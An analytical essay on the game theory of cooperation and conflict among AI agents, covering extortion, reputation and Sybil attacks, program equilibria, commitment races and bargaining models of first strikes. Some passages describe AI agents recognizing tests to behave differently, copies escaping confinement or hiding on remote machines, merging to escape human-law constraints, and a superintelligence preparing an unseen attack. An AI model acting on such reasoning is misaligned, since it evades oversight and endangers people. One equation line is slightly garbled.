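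The unequal cooperation that results is closer to coercion than to trust, since the extorting agent withholds cooperation until its partner accepts worse terms. Press and Dyson argue that the outcome depends on whether the partner recognizes that the extorting agent could change strategy. A partner that merely adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will gradually come to comply fully, while one that understands the situation may refuse, lowering both scores, in the hope of better terms. Refusal is useless, however, if the extorting agent has fixed its rule and will no longer reconsider it.

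Extortion does worse when agents have many partners. Suppose a population contains extorting agents of this kind and forgiving agents that play generous tit for tat, which overlooks 20% of defections. The table shows what each type earns per round in the long run.

| | Against a forgiving agent | Against an extorting agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgiving agent earns** | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| **Extorting agent earns** | 1.6 | 1.0 |

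The extorting agent earns more than any forgiving agent it meets, but it would earn even more by being forgiving itself, whichever kind of partner it has. If agents copy whatever earns most, extortion should therefore die out. It can survive in a very small population. For example, if one extorting agent and one forgiving agent meet only each other, the extorting agent gets 1.6 and the forgiving agent gets 1.2, so extortion is the strategy that would be copied.

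In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) reached this conclusion for a much wider set of strategies. They simulated populations of 100 players who began with extortion and tended to copy successful strategies. These populations moved to generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. In all but the smallest populations, many generous strategies also resist replacement by any other strategy.

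People resist extortion too. In an experiment reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even when refusing lowered their own earnings.

One exception might matter for AI. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion can succeed between two separate populations when one evolves more slowly than the other. By analogy, a dominant provider that rarely changes its agent's policy could extort many small firms whose agents quickly adapt to it. Extortion may also last longer if developers reward agents for beating their partners instead of for their own earnings.

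### Reputation and the judging of punishers

Reputation lets agents cooperate with partners they will never meet again, which theorists call indirect reciprocity. In Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's model, one player decides whether to help another, and the helper loses less than the recipient gains. Under their simplest rule, image scoring, helping improves a player's reputation and refusing harms it. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports later theorists' finding that this rule cannot keep cooperation stable when errors occur.

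Image scoring, however, penalizes agents that punish cheats. Suppose the retailer's agent cheats someone and the supermarket's agent refuses to deal with it. An observer that sees only the refusal lowers the supermarket agent's score and refuses to help it, and another agent may then lower the observer's score. An agent that wants to protect its reputation should therefore keep helping cheats, but if every agent does this, cheating goes unpunished. To judge a refusal properly, an observer has to know which agent was refused and what reputation it had.

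Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for norms that use this extra information. Each norm combines a rule for judging players with a rule for when to help. The judging rule labels a player good or bad based on its action, its own reputation and the other party's. Each of these has two possible values, so there are eight cases to label and 2⁸ = 256 possible judging rules. The helping rule depends only on the two reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that only eight of the 4,096 combinations sustain cooperation against both defectors and rare players who behave in some other way, even with occasional errors. Under all eight, a player with a good reputation can refuse to help one with a bad reputation without losing its own.

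A single score may therefore be a poor basis for cooperation among AI agents. A marketplace would need to record why an agent refused a deal, or at least whom it refused. It would then have to reveal more about who deals with whom, and agents could try to present an ordinary betrayal as a justified punishment.

### New names, copies and successors

The thresholds above assume that a betrayer gets 1 per round once others know what it did. If it can expect *w* per round instead, the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − *w*), or δ ≥ 1/(3 − *w*) for the delivery agents. δ must then be at least 0.67 when *w* is 1.5 and at least 0.83 when *w* is 1.8. Once *w* reaches 2, no probability of future business is high enough to deter betrayal.

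A new name can raise *w* well above that level. If registering is free and others trust newcomers, a cheat can take 3 in every round and return each time as a stranger. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a game where each payoff is 1 lower than in the delivery agents' game. In each round players meet at random, and newcomers replace a share α of them. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by contributing while established players sometimes defect against them, because a cheat that changed its name would have to go through this again.

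These dues lower the average payoff by about α/(2 − α). If 10% of the players leave each round, the average falls from 2 to 1.95, and if 20% leave, it falls to 1.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better. The average loss is small, but the loss is heavy for agents created for one task, because they incur the dues and disappear before they benefit from good standing.

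An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee large enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each participant a single identifier that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary would check that nobody gets two, and cryptography would prevent it from learning which identifier belongs to whom. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one identifier per owner instead of one per program, since one owner can run any number of agents.

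ERC-8004, an early attempt to give AI agents public reputations, shows what happens without such a check. It is a standard for registering agents and collecting ratings of them on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains. On each blockchain, at most 15% of agents had a valid registration file listing a live service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of Sybil behaviour, in which one party operates many false identities. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than 6 cents. These results come from the registry's first months, but they suggest that many of its ratings were almost useless to a cautious agent.

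There are ways to make fakery more expensive. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), theorists have proved that no reputation system that treats all identities alike can withstand Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many fake identities, but some systems that treat identities differently can. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this idea by rating a seller according to how payments connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. They tested the method on records of 66 million payments by AI agents. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what the targeted buyers spent and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method. A newcomer with no links to a buyer's network may still struggle to win its first customer.

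Even if a name lasts, the agent behind it may change. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not deal with replaced code or agents that change. If the retailer installs a new model under its agent's old name, the record describes a predecessor that may have behaved differently. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so an owner could sell a good name. The prospect of a sale gives the owner a reason to stay honest until the sale, but the buyer might want the name only to exploit the trust it carries.

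Replacing an agent can also change its incentives. Suppose the relationship between the two firms continues with probability 0.9 after each round and, if it does, the retailer keeps the same version of its agent with probability 0.5. If the agent acts for the retailer, δ is 0.9. If it cares only about its own payoffs, δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold. An agent therefore has more to lose from a betrayal if it expects its successor to share its goals.

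Reputation might deter betrayal more effectively when an agent has copies. If partners hold all the copies responsible for what any one of them does, the whole group could lose its future business after a single betrayal. With ten copies at δ = 0.8, the group's expected loss would be 40, compared with 4 for a single agent. The additional loss would deter a copy only if it cared about the others' losses, and honest agents would suffer whenever somebody tampered with one of their copies.

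### Betrayals that nobody can punish

At δ = 0.8, the prospect of future business is worth 4 units to a delivery agent, so it can deter any single betrayal that gains the agent less than 4. But a good reputation may give the agent access to much larger amounts. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that attracts more business as its record improves. The agent can stay honest, or take part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. A better reputation therefore increases both the amount it can steal and the future business it would lose by stealing.

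Gatta and colleagues consider a form of agreed enforcement in which an agent loses a deposit if it cheats. If the delivery agent would gain 10 units by betrayal and future business is worth 4, a deposit of 6 would remove the temptation. But deposits make honest work more expensive, and they help only if someone can detect the betrayal and seize the deposit.

A betrayal can also leave the victim unable to respond, for example when one agent takes over the machines that its partner runs on. Suppose the attacker can then earn 2.5 per round alone. Cooperating forever would earn it 2/(1 − δ), while betrayal earns 3 + 2.5δ/(1 − δ), which is more at every value of δ. Patience normally supports cooperation, but here it increases the gain from betrayal, because a patient agent gives more weight to the later rounds, in which it earns 2.5 instead of 2. A partner that expects this may want to attack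 first.

Other agents can deter a betrayal if they would remain strong enough to punish it and the betrayer would still need their business. Partners can also limit what is at stake at any one time. For example, they could split a trade worth 100 units into 50 steps of 2, so that neither side ever gains much by walking away. This is harder when what they are trading cannot be divided, such as control over a shared system, because whoever receives it may no longer need the other's cooperation.

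## Can AI systems prove their intentions to each other?

Repeated dealings deter betrayal only if someone can respond to it later. An agent that could check in advance what its partner will do would not need those later rounds. People cannot check each other this way, but software might be able to. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

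In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the game theorist gives the example of a charity that lets an AI system decide how to give away its money. The charity could publish the system's code so that others could see how it would respond to them. Human institutions have a little of this transparency. Others can learn something about how a government will act from its constitution, or from a policy of never negotiating with terrorists.

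### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two delivery agents play their prisoner's dilemma only once, with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both contribute, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. This time, each owner submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses whether to contribute or defect. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could gain by submitting a different one.

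Tennenholtz proposes a program that contributes if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each gets 2. If the retailer submits anything else, the supermarket's program defects and the retailer gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even without future business or a reputation to protect. In the ordinary game, an agent could defect without affecting its partner's move, whereas here switching to another program makes the partner defect.

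As in repeated games, the same method can support many outcomes, including unequal ones. Oesterheld mentions a pair of programs in which one always contributes and the other contributes only 60% of the time. With the delivery payoffs, they would get 1.2 and 2.4. Both would get more than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection, so neither owner gains by deviating if the other program responds with defection. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a program that always defects ignores what it reads.

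Cooperation that depends on programs being exact copies is fragile. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Tennenholtz's program defects if the other program has even an added comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Two owners could agree on the code beforehand, but this is difficult when the programs do complicated work and different people write them at different times.

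### Cooperation through proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) have programs search for a proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot contributes if it can prove that its partner will contribute to it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never contributes to a partner that defects against it.

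The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each contributes only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent with the rule. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, determines which one occurs. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. This is not trivial, because a proof system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true.

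Let A be the statement that the first FairBot contributes, and B the statement that the second one does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first FairBot contributes if B is provable, and the second contributes if A is provable.
2. If A and B are both provable, they are therefore both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. The proof system can establish step 3 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
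5. Both FairBots find the proof, and both contribute.

FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation, and that choice affects the outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also studies the reverse program, which contributes unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of this more generous-looking program find a proof of mutual defection and get 1 each. The paper also solves the open problem of what happens when the reverse program meets a version of FairBot with a limited search. FairBot defects and gets 3, while the reverse program contributes and gets 0.

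Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits partners that cooperate unconditionally, so an agent is safe among such programs only if its cooperation depends on its partner's.

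Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, but later work showed that cooperation through Löb's theorem still works if both programs search far enough. A bigger problem is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Filan suggests that the proofs in these models might represent well-founded beliefs, but is unsure whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for beliefs that fall short of proof.

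### Cooperation through simulation

A program could instead run its partner's code and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple solution. With a small probability ε, the program contributes without simulating its partner. Otherwise, it simulates how the partner acts towards it and does the same.

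When two such programs interact, each layer of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. The last program contributes, and every program above it copies that choice, so both agents contribute. The chain has (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 when ε is 5% and 99 when ε is 1%.

To see why cheating does not pay, suppose a partner contributes with probability *p*. Oesterheld's program then contributes with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, so the partner's expected payoff is

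1 − *p* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

This rises with *p* whenever ε is below one half, so the partner should always contribute. At ε = 5%, it would get 1.1 by always defecting and 2 by always contributing. The calculation resembles the one for tit for tat in a repeated game, which deters cheating when δ is at least one half. Here 1 − ε replaces δ, and simulated rounds deter cheating instead of future ones.

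The method only requires a program to run its partner's code, not to understand it. It also works alongside proof-based methods, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses. For example, a program might contribute if it can prove "if I contribute, my partner will too", which is easy to prove about a partner that copies what it sees.

Simulation is harder to use in larger groups. With three agents, each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those simulations would launch 2(1 − ε) more on average. That is more than one when ε is below one half, so the process may never end. Simulating one partner chosen at random avoids this, but if that partner defects, the program cannot distinguish cheating from punishment of another agent.

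Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. The programs can then sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve all of these outcomes. A group of AI agents might therefore need a source of random numbers that all of them accept.

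### When agents see only part of each other

Simulation fails if a program can tell whether it is in a simulation, because it could then contribute there and defect in reality. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

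A program can pass every behavioural test and still act differently on any input outside the tests. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the concern that AI systems recognize when people are evaluating them. Testing deters cheating only if a program cannot distinguish tests from real dealings.

Partial information about a partner can be enough for cooperation when it reveals something about how the partner behaves. Duclaux and colleagues had eight programs play the prisoner's dilemma with incomplete information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about a partner's identity that this information removed, and varied how confident a program had to be that its partner was suitable before it would cooperate.

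Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough if the information was about behaviour, and 0.07 was enough if it was about the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

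These thresholds depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, so they are not estimates for real AI systems, but they suggest that agents may not need to know everything about each other to cooperate if they accept some risk. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger, because in their application the agents are supposed to check each other and mutual cooperation represents collusion. They conclude that how much agents can learn about one another matters for safety.

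### Language models that read each other's programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code. The researchers showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would contribute in all ten rounds against a partner that always contributed. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time, so it was not simply recognizing famous strategies by name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

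In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. After each ten-round game, they could read the opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and sometimes wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

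Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In a harder game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, the purely self-interested type won. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first game they played and relied more on past results in later ones, so direct reciprocity remained important even when agents could read each other's code.

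These experiments show that models can use readable programs to deal with each other. They provide little evidence about whether one model can verify another's intentions, because a model can read the other's program but can't inspect the model that wrote it. An agent that submits an honest program could later submit a dishonest one. Each agent also needs assurance that the program it has read is the one that will run. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs both programs, so the owners have to rely on that computer much as they would on a mediator.

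Current models may be able to do more with proofs than these experiments suggest. Duclaux and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus and Claude Fable to write most of the roughly 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics behind their results. This makes proof-based agreements between small programs more practical, but the neural networks that write the proofs remain just as hard to interpret.

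### Merging into a single agent

Two agents could merge instead of checking each other indefinitely. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that hidden information will prevent some good deals. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and staff to act in the owners' interests.

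Dai thinks that AI systems could also avoid this last drawback by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and giving it all their information and assets. Each would have to check the new system only once, while it is being built, which Dai considers much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

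If a successor controlled both delivery operations and weighted their payoffs equally, it would choose mutual contribution, which yields a total of 4, compared with 3 if only one side contributed and 2 if neither did. But if the retailer's payoff had a weight above two thirds, the successor would do best by giving the retailer 3 and the supermarket nothing. The supermarket's agent would then be better off refusing to merge, since it can get 1 without a deal. Even weights that seem fair could have this effect if one goal turned out to be much easier to achieve than the other.

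Critics of the idea point out that today's AI systems have no formula that states their goals. Whatever goals they have may be mixed up with everything else their neural networks do. Dai answers that the agents could combine their goals without writing them down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those goals and build a successor that pursues a mixture of them. If that failed, they could negotiate the successor's values directly.

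Dai expects systems that cannot separate out their goals to lose ground to systems that can, because being able to merge would be a competitive advantage. However, an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing may do better still. Dai replies that this cooperation would come with some mechanism to make it mutual. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents can already verify what each of them is doing.

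AI systems may not be able to verify each other's intentions by inspection. With current methods, researchers who examine a neural network can learn only a limited amount about what it will do. An agent could run a copy of its partner in test scenarios, but the copy might behave well only because it recognized the test. The copy might also escape, since AIs would find it hard to confine a capable AI for the same reasons people do.

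Building a successor together helps somewhat, because both agents can choose its training data and watch the whole process. But human developers have the same access to their own models and still cannot reliably tell what goals the models have learned. Dai's proposal would work much better if AI systems first solved that problem.

An agent might also show its partner one program and then run another. Merging partly answers this objection, because what the original agents run no longer matters once they have given up everything they own. But they might keep something back, and software can hide a copy of itself on a distant machine, unlike a person, whom the authorities can physically find. The successor's builders would therefore have to check that nobody had kept anything, which is feasible for money and machines but harder for knowledge, because it is easy to copy.

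Dai also considered minds that can change their own goals but cannot merge. They could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm the change. But once only two groups remained, there might be no third party left.

Merging could be bad for people. The economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots obeyed the same laws with each other as with us. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objects that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. Dai adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Systems under human control might then be at a disadvantage.

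### Disclosure as a bargaining choice

The agents discussed so far try to find out what their partners will do, but they may also need to know what their partners want or how strong they are. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) argue in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier work on transparent agents neglected this kind of private information.

Suppose the retailer's agent can build a forecasting system at a cost of 20 and sell it to the supermarket's agent. The system is worth either 80 or 30 to the buyer. The buyer knows which, but the seller thinks both are equally likely. If the seller must name a single price, it will ask for 80 and expect a profit of 30, because a price of 30 would bring a profit of only 10. Half the time, the system is worth only 30 to the buyer and no sale takes place, although both agents would have gained from a price between 20 and 30.

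The buyer could prove how much it values the system, but the seller would then charge that full amount. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that agents disclose private information only if their partners commit to using it in an agreed way. For example, the buyer's program might reveal the buyer's value only if the seller's program was committed to leaving the buyer a tenth of the gain. The price would then be 74 or 29, so the buyer would gain 6 or 1 instead of nothing. The seller's expected profit would rise from 30 to 31.5.

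DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such arrangements can reach outcomes in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. The arrangements do not need a mediator, but the agents must be able to verify what their partners disclose.

Agents that threaten each other face the same choice. An agent that proves its strength may persuade a rival not to attack, and private information about strength is a standard explanation for war. But the proof might also show the rival where the agent's defences are weak, or that the agent is weaker than the rival believed. A conditional program could withhold the evidence until the rival had committed not to exploit it.

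Some agents will prefer secrecy whatever conditions they could set on disclosure. Oesterheld observes that financial firms do not want competitors to know how their trading algorithms work, because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. Agents may therefore be most open with partners when they expect large joint gains, and least open with the rivals they have most reason to fear.

### Commitment races

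Agents can use published programs to make threats as well as promises. Suppose the retailer first publishes a program it cannot change. The program contributes 60% of the time if the supermarket's program always contributes, and otherwise always defects. The supermarket's best response is to always contribute, which gives it 1.2 and the retailer 2.4. If the supermarket had published such a program first, it would have got the 2.4.

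Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does. If they publish these programs at the same time, neither program meets the other's demand, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 2 each. The damage could be much greater if the threat were to destroy something rather than to refuse to contribute.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents that care only about consequences are especially prone to commitment races. These agents do not consider whether a partner acted maliciously to create the options they now face. Once the partner has committed itself, they give in because resisting would leave them worse off. A partner that foresees this has good reason to commit first. Being able to read another agent's program can then be a disadvantage, because an agent that cannot see a threat will not respond to it.

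One proposed remedy is to design an agent that treats its partner best when the partner's code shows that it will accept a fair division. The partner then has a reason to be fair and to make its fairness easy to check. But two agents may disagree about what is fair, and if each has bound itself to its own view, their commitments will still conflict.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposed solution might keep slightly overlapping demands from escalating to disaster, such as when two agents each insist on 55% of a gain.

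Greater intelligence might help agents avoid these races, but they may have to make the most important choices early. A system can be very good at solving problems alone without understanding how its commitments will affect others. Its developers could also make a poor commitment on its behalf, and the system might not be able to undo it once it understood the danger.

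## When would a capable agent strike first instead of making a deal?

Agents that cannot use their code to commit to an agreement may be tempted to take what they want by force. States are in a similar position, because no higher authority enforces their agreements. But war destroys resources, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on a division close to the outcome they expect from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to do this, and researchers have since applied his model to AI systems.

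### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a group of data centres. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B. A can then expect *p* − c_A from a fight, and B can expect 1 − *p* − c_B. Both prefer a peaceful split that gives A a share *x* if

*p* − c_A < *x* < *p* + c_B.

This bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Fighting would cost each side $20 and give each an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting.

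A deal in this range does not require goodwill. If A would probably win a fight, B will concede most of the prize to avoid one, so the resulting peace rests more on coercion than on trust.

The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize, but some prizes seem indivisible, such as the only administrator account of a shared system. Fearon doubts that indivisibility causes many wars, because the sides can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one or take turns. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) adds that a lottery that gives A the same chance of winning the prize as a fight would is always better for both sides, because it destroys nothing.

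AI agents might find such a lottery easy to set up. In his research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Jesse Clifton imagines two countries that get the odds from a war simulator they both trust, then draw the winner at random using those odds. But the loser would have nothing and could still start a real fight to try to win the prize, so the lottery works only if something makes the loser accept the result.

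### Bluffing and hidden strength

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. If each side in the $100 dispute believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects $55 from a fight, and no division gives both that much. Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so each side must know something the other does not. They could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each gains by appearing stronger than it is.

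An agent may even choose to risk war. Suppose A and B are evenly matched in a dispute over 100 units, and a fight would cost A 10. It would cost B either 10 or 40, which A considers equally likely. If A demands 60, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept only if a fight would cost it 40. The larger demand gives A 90 half the time and a fight the other half. The fight is worth 40 to A (an even chance of winning 100, minus the cost of 10), so A averages 65 and does better by demanding 90, even though this leads to war half the time. B could announce that fighting would cost it only 10, but it would say that in either case, so A would learn nothing.

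An action that a weaker agent would not dare to take, such as mobilizing troops, is more convincing than an announcement, but it can make war more likely. Proving its strength can also make an agent weaker. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but as Fearon explains, it could not reveal how it planned to win without making victory less likely. An AI agent that had found a flaw in its rival's software would have the same problem, because the rival could repair the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

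Agents that can verify each other's claims should have fewer wars of this kind. But Powell warns that better information does not always bring peace. As British leaders grew surer of Hitler's aims during 1939, they concluded that they could not accommodate him. Some civil wars also continue for years after both sides have learned each other's abilities well.

### When power is about to shift

Two sides that know everything about each other may still face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose the prize now yields 1 in each of two periods, and A's chance of winning a fight falls from *p* in the first period to *p* − Δ in the second. Whoever wins a fight in the first period keeps the prize for both. Here δ is the value today of one unit received in the second period, not the chance of another round as in the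 discussion of repeated games.

If A attacks at once, it can expect *p*(1 + δ) − c_A. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, B is stronger and offers A only what A could get by fighting, *p* − Δ − c_A. A therefore attacks if

A capable agent would strike first instead of making a deal when *p*(1 + δ) − c_A > 1 + δ(*p* − Δ − c_A), which simplifies to δΔ > 1 − *p* + c_A(1 − δ).

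With *p* = 0.9, c_A = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the threshold for Δ is about 0.12. A will attack if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 90% to below about 78%.

Suppose A expects its chance of winning a war to fall to 60%. Attacking now is then worth 1.61 to A, and waiting is worth at most 1.45. B could make up the difference by promising A 0.68 of the second prize instead of 0.5, and B would still do better than in a war it would probably lose. But A knows that once the second period arrives, it could get only 0.5 by fighting and B would have no reason to give it more, so A attacks in the first period.

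Neither side in this example is hostile or misinformed. Fearon points out that the declining side strikes because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. Reading B's intentions would not reassure A, because it would confirm that B plans to give A 0.5. A would need a contract or program that B could not change later, or good reason to trust B to give it 0.68 anyway.

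With only two periods, evenly matched agents facing these losses from war would never fight over a coming shift, because B could hand over more in the first period than A could expect from a war. Powell's version has no last period, so one period's prize is small compared with all the later ones. If both sides are very patient and fighting destroys a share *d* of the prize in every period, war follows whenever the shift, Δ, is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), whatever the starting odds. If war would destroy 10% of the prize, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough to cause a war.

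Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power when one side consists of AI systems. Their performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may increasingly speed up their own development. If two AI systems improve at the same pace, though, their odds against each other stay the same. The danger comes from a breakthrough or a large delivery of chips that only one of them gets.

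In Powell's analysis, the shift that matters is the one that occurs between consecutive chances to renegotiate. Agents that can revise their deal every day may therefore cope with a 30-point change spread over a year, but not with one that happens overnight when a rival installs a new model.

### The security dilemma and first strikes

An agent can also provoke an attack by trying to protect itself. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes the dilemma as follows: many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy threatened every country with colonies or a coast. AI agents would face this dilemma whenever the same work serves both defence and attack. For example, an agent that looks for flaws in widely used software may only want to repair its own systems, but it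 also learns how to break into others that run the same software.

Fearon objects that the security dilemma alone does not explain war, since two frightened sides could still make a deal. A deal is harder to keep if striking first improves the odds of winning. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The table shows which shares for A would give neither side a reason to launch a surprise attack.

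| Chance that the side striking first wins | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 55% | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 60% | exactly 0.50 |
| 65% | none |

At 65%, each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both that much. Both would still prefer an even split to a war on equal terms, but neither can count on the other to respect it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not deter an attack, because a dead partner cannot retaliate.

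Such extreme cases may be rare. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but Fearon finds no sign that they thought this advantage made war unavoidable. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous.

An agent has less reason to strike early if it could survive an attack. Jervis notes that states that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do. An AI agent with many independent copies and offline backups could do the same, while one running in a single data centre might react to the first ambiguous warning. This safety helps most when the agent would still lose a great deal if cooperation broke down. If it were so strong that it had nothing to fear from others, it would also have less reason to treat them well.

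An agent may attack even when its defences work, if maintaining them takes too many resources. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell shows that when both sides are very patient, at least one of them prefers war if fighting would destroy less than they spend on deterrence. If two AI agents had to devote 30% of their combined resources to guarding against each other, a war that destroyed 20% could look better than an endless standoff. The burden of defence therefore gives agents a reason to eliminate their rivals as well as a reason to seek trust.

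### Can defenders make attacking unprofitable?

A self-interested agent will hold back from attacking if discovery is likely enough and the punishment severe enough. A 2026 argument holds that many powers can coexist without a ruler strong enough to punish any of them, provided they keep attackers at a disadvantage. A complicated attack gives the defender many chances to notice it. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of discovery, the attacker has a 36% chance of completing it unseen. Larger attacks are also harder to hide, and anyone who takes part might expose them. Many people who work on security assume instead that attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to stop every attempt and an attacker needs to succeed only once. If they are right, independent powers might remain at peace only under a ruler who can punish any of them.

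Critics answer that this argument assumes the victim survives, somebody can punish the attacker, and rivals can watch everything the attacker does. A superintelligent AI system might use a weapon that nobody had prepared for. Before attacking, it might also move some of its equipment underground or into space, where others could not see or reach it.

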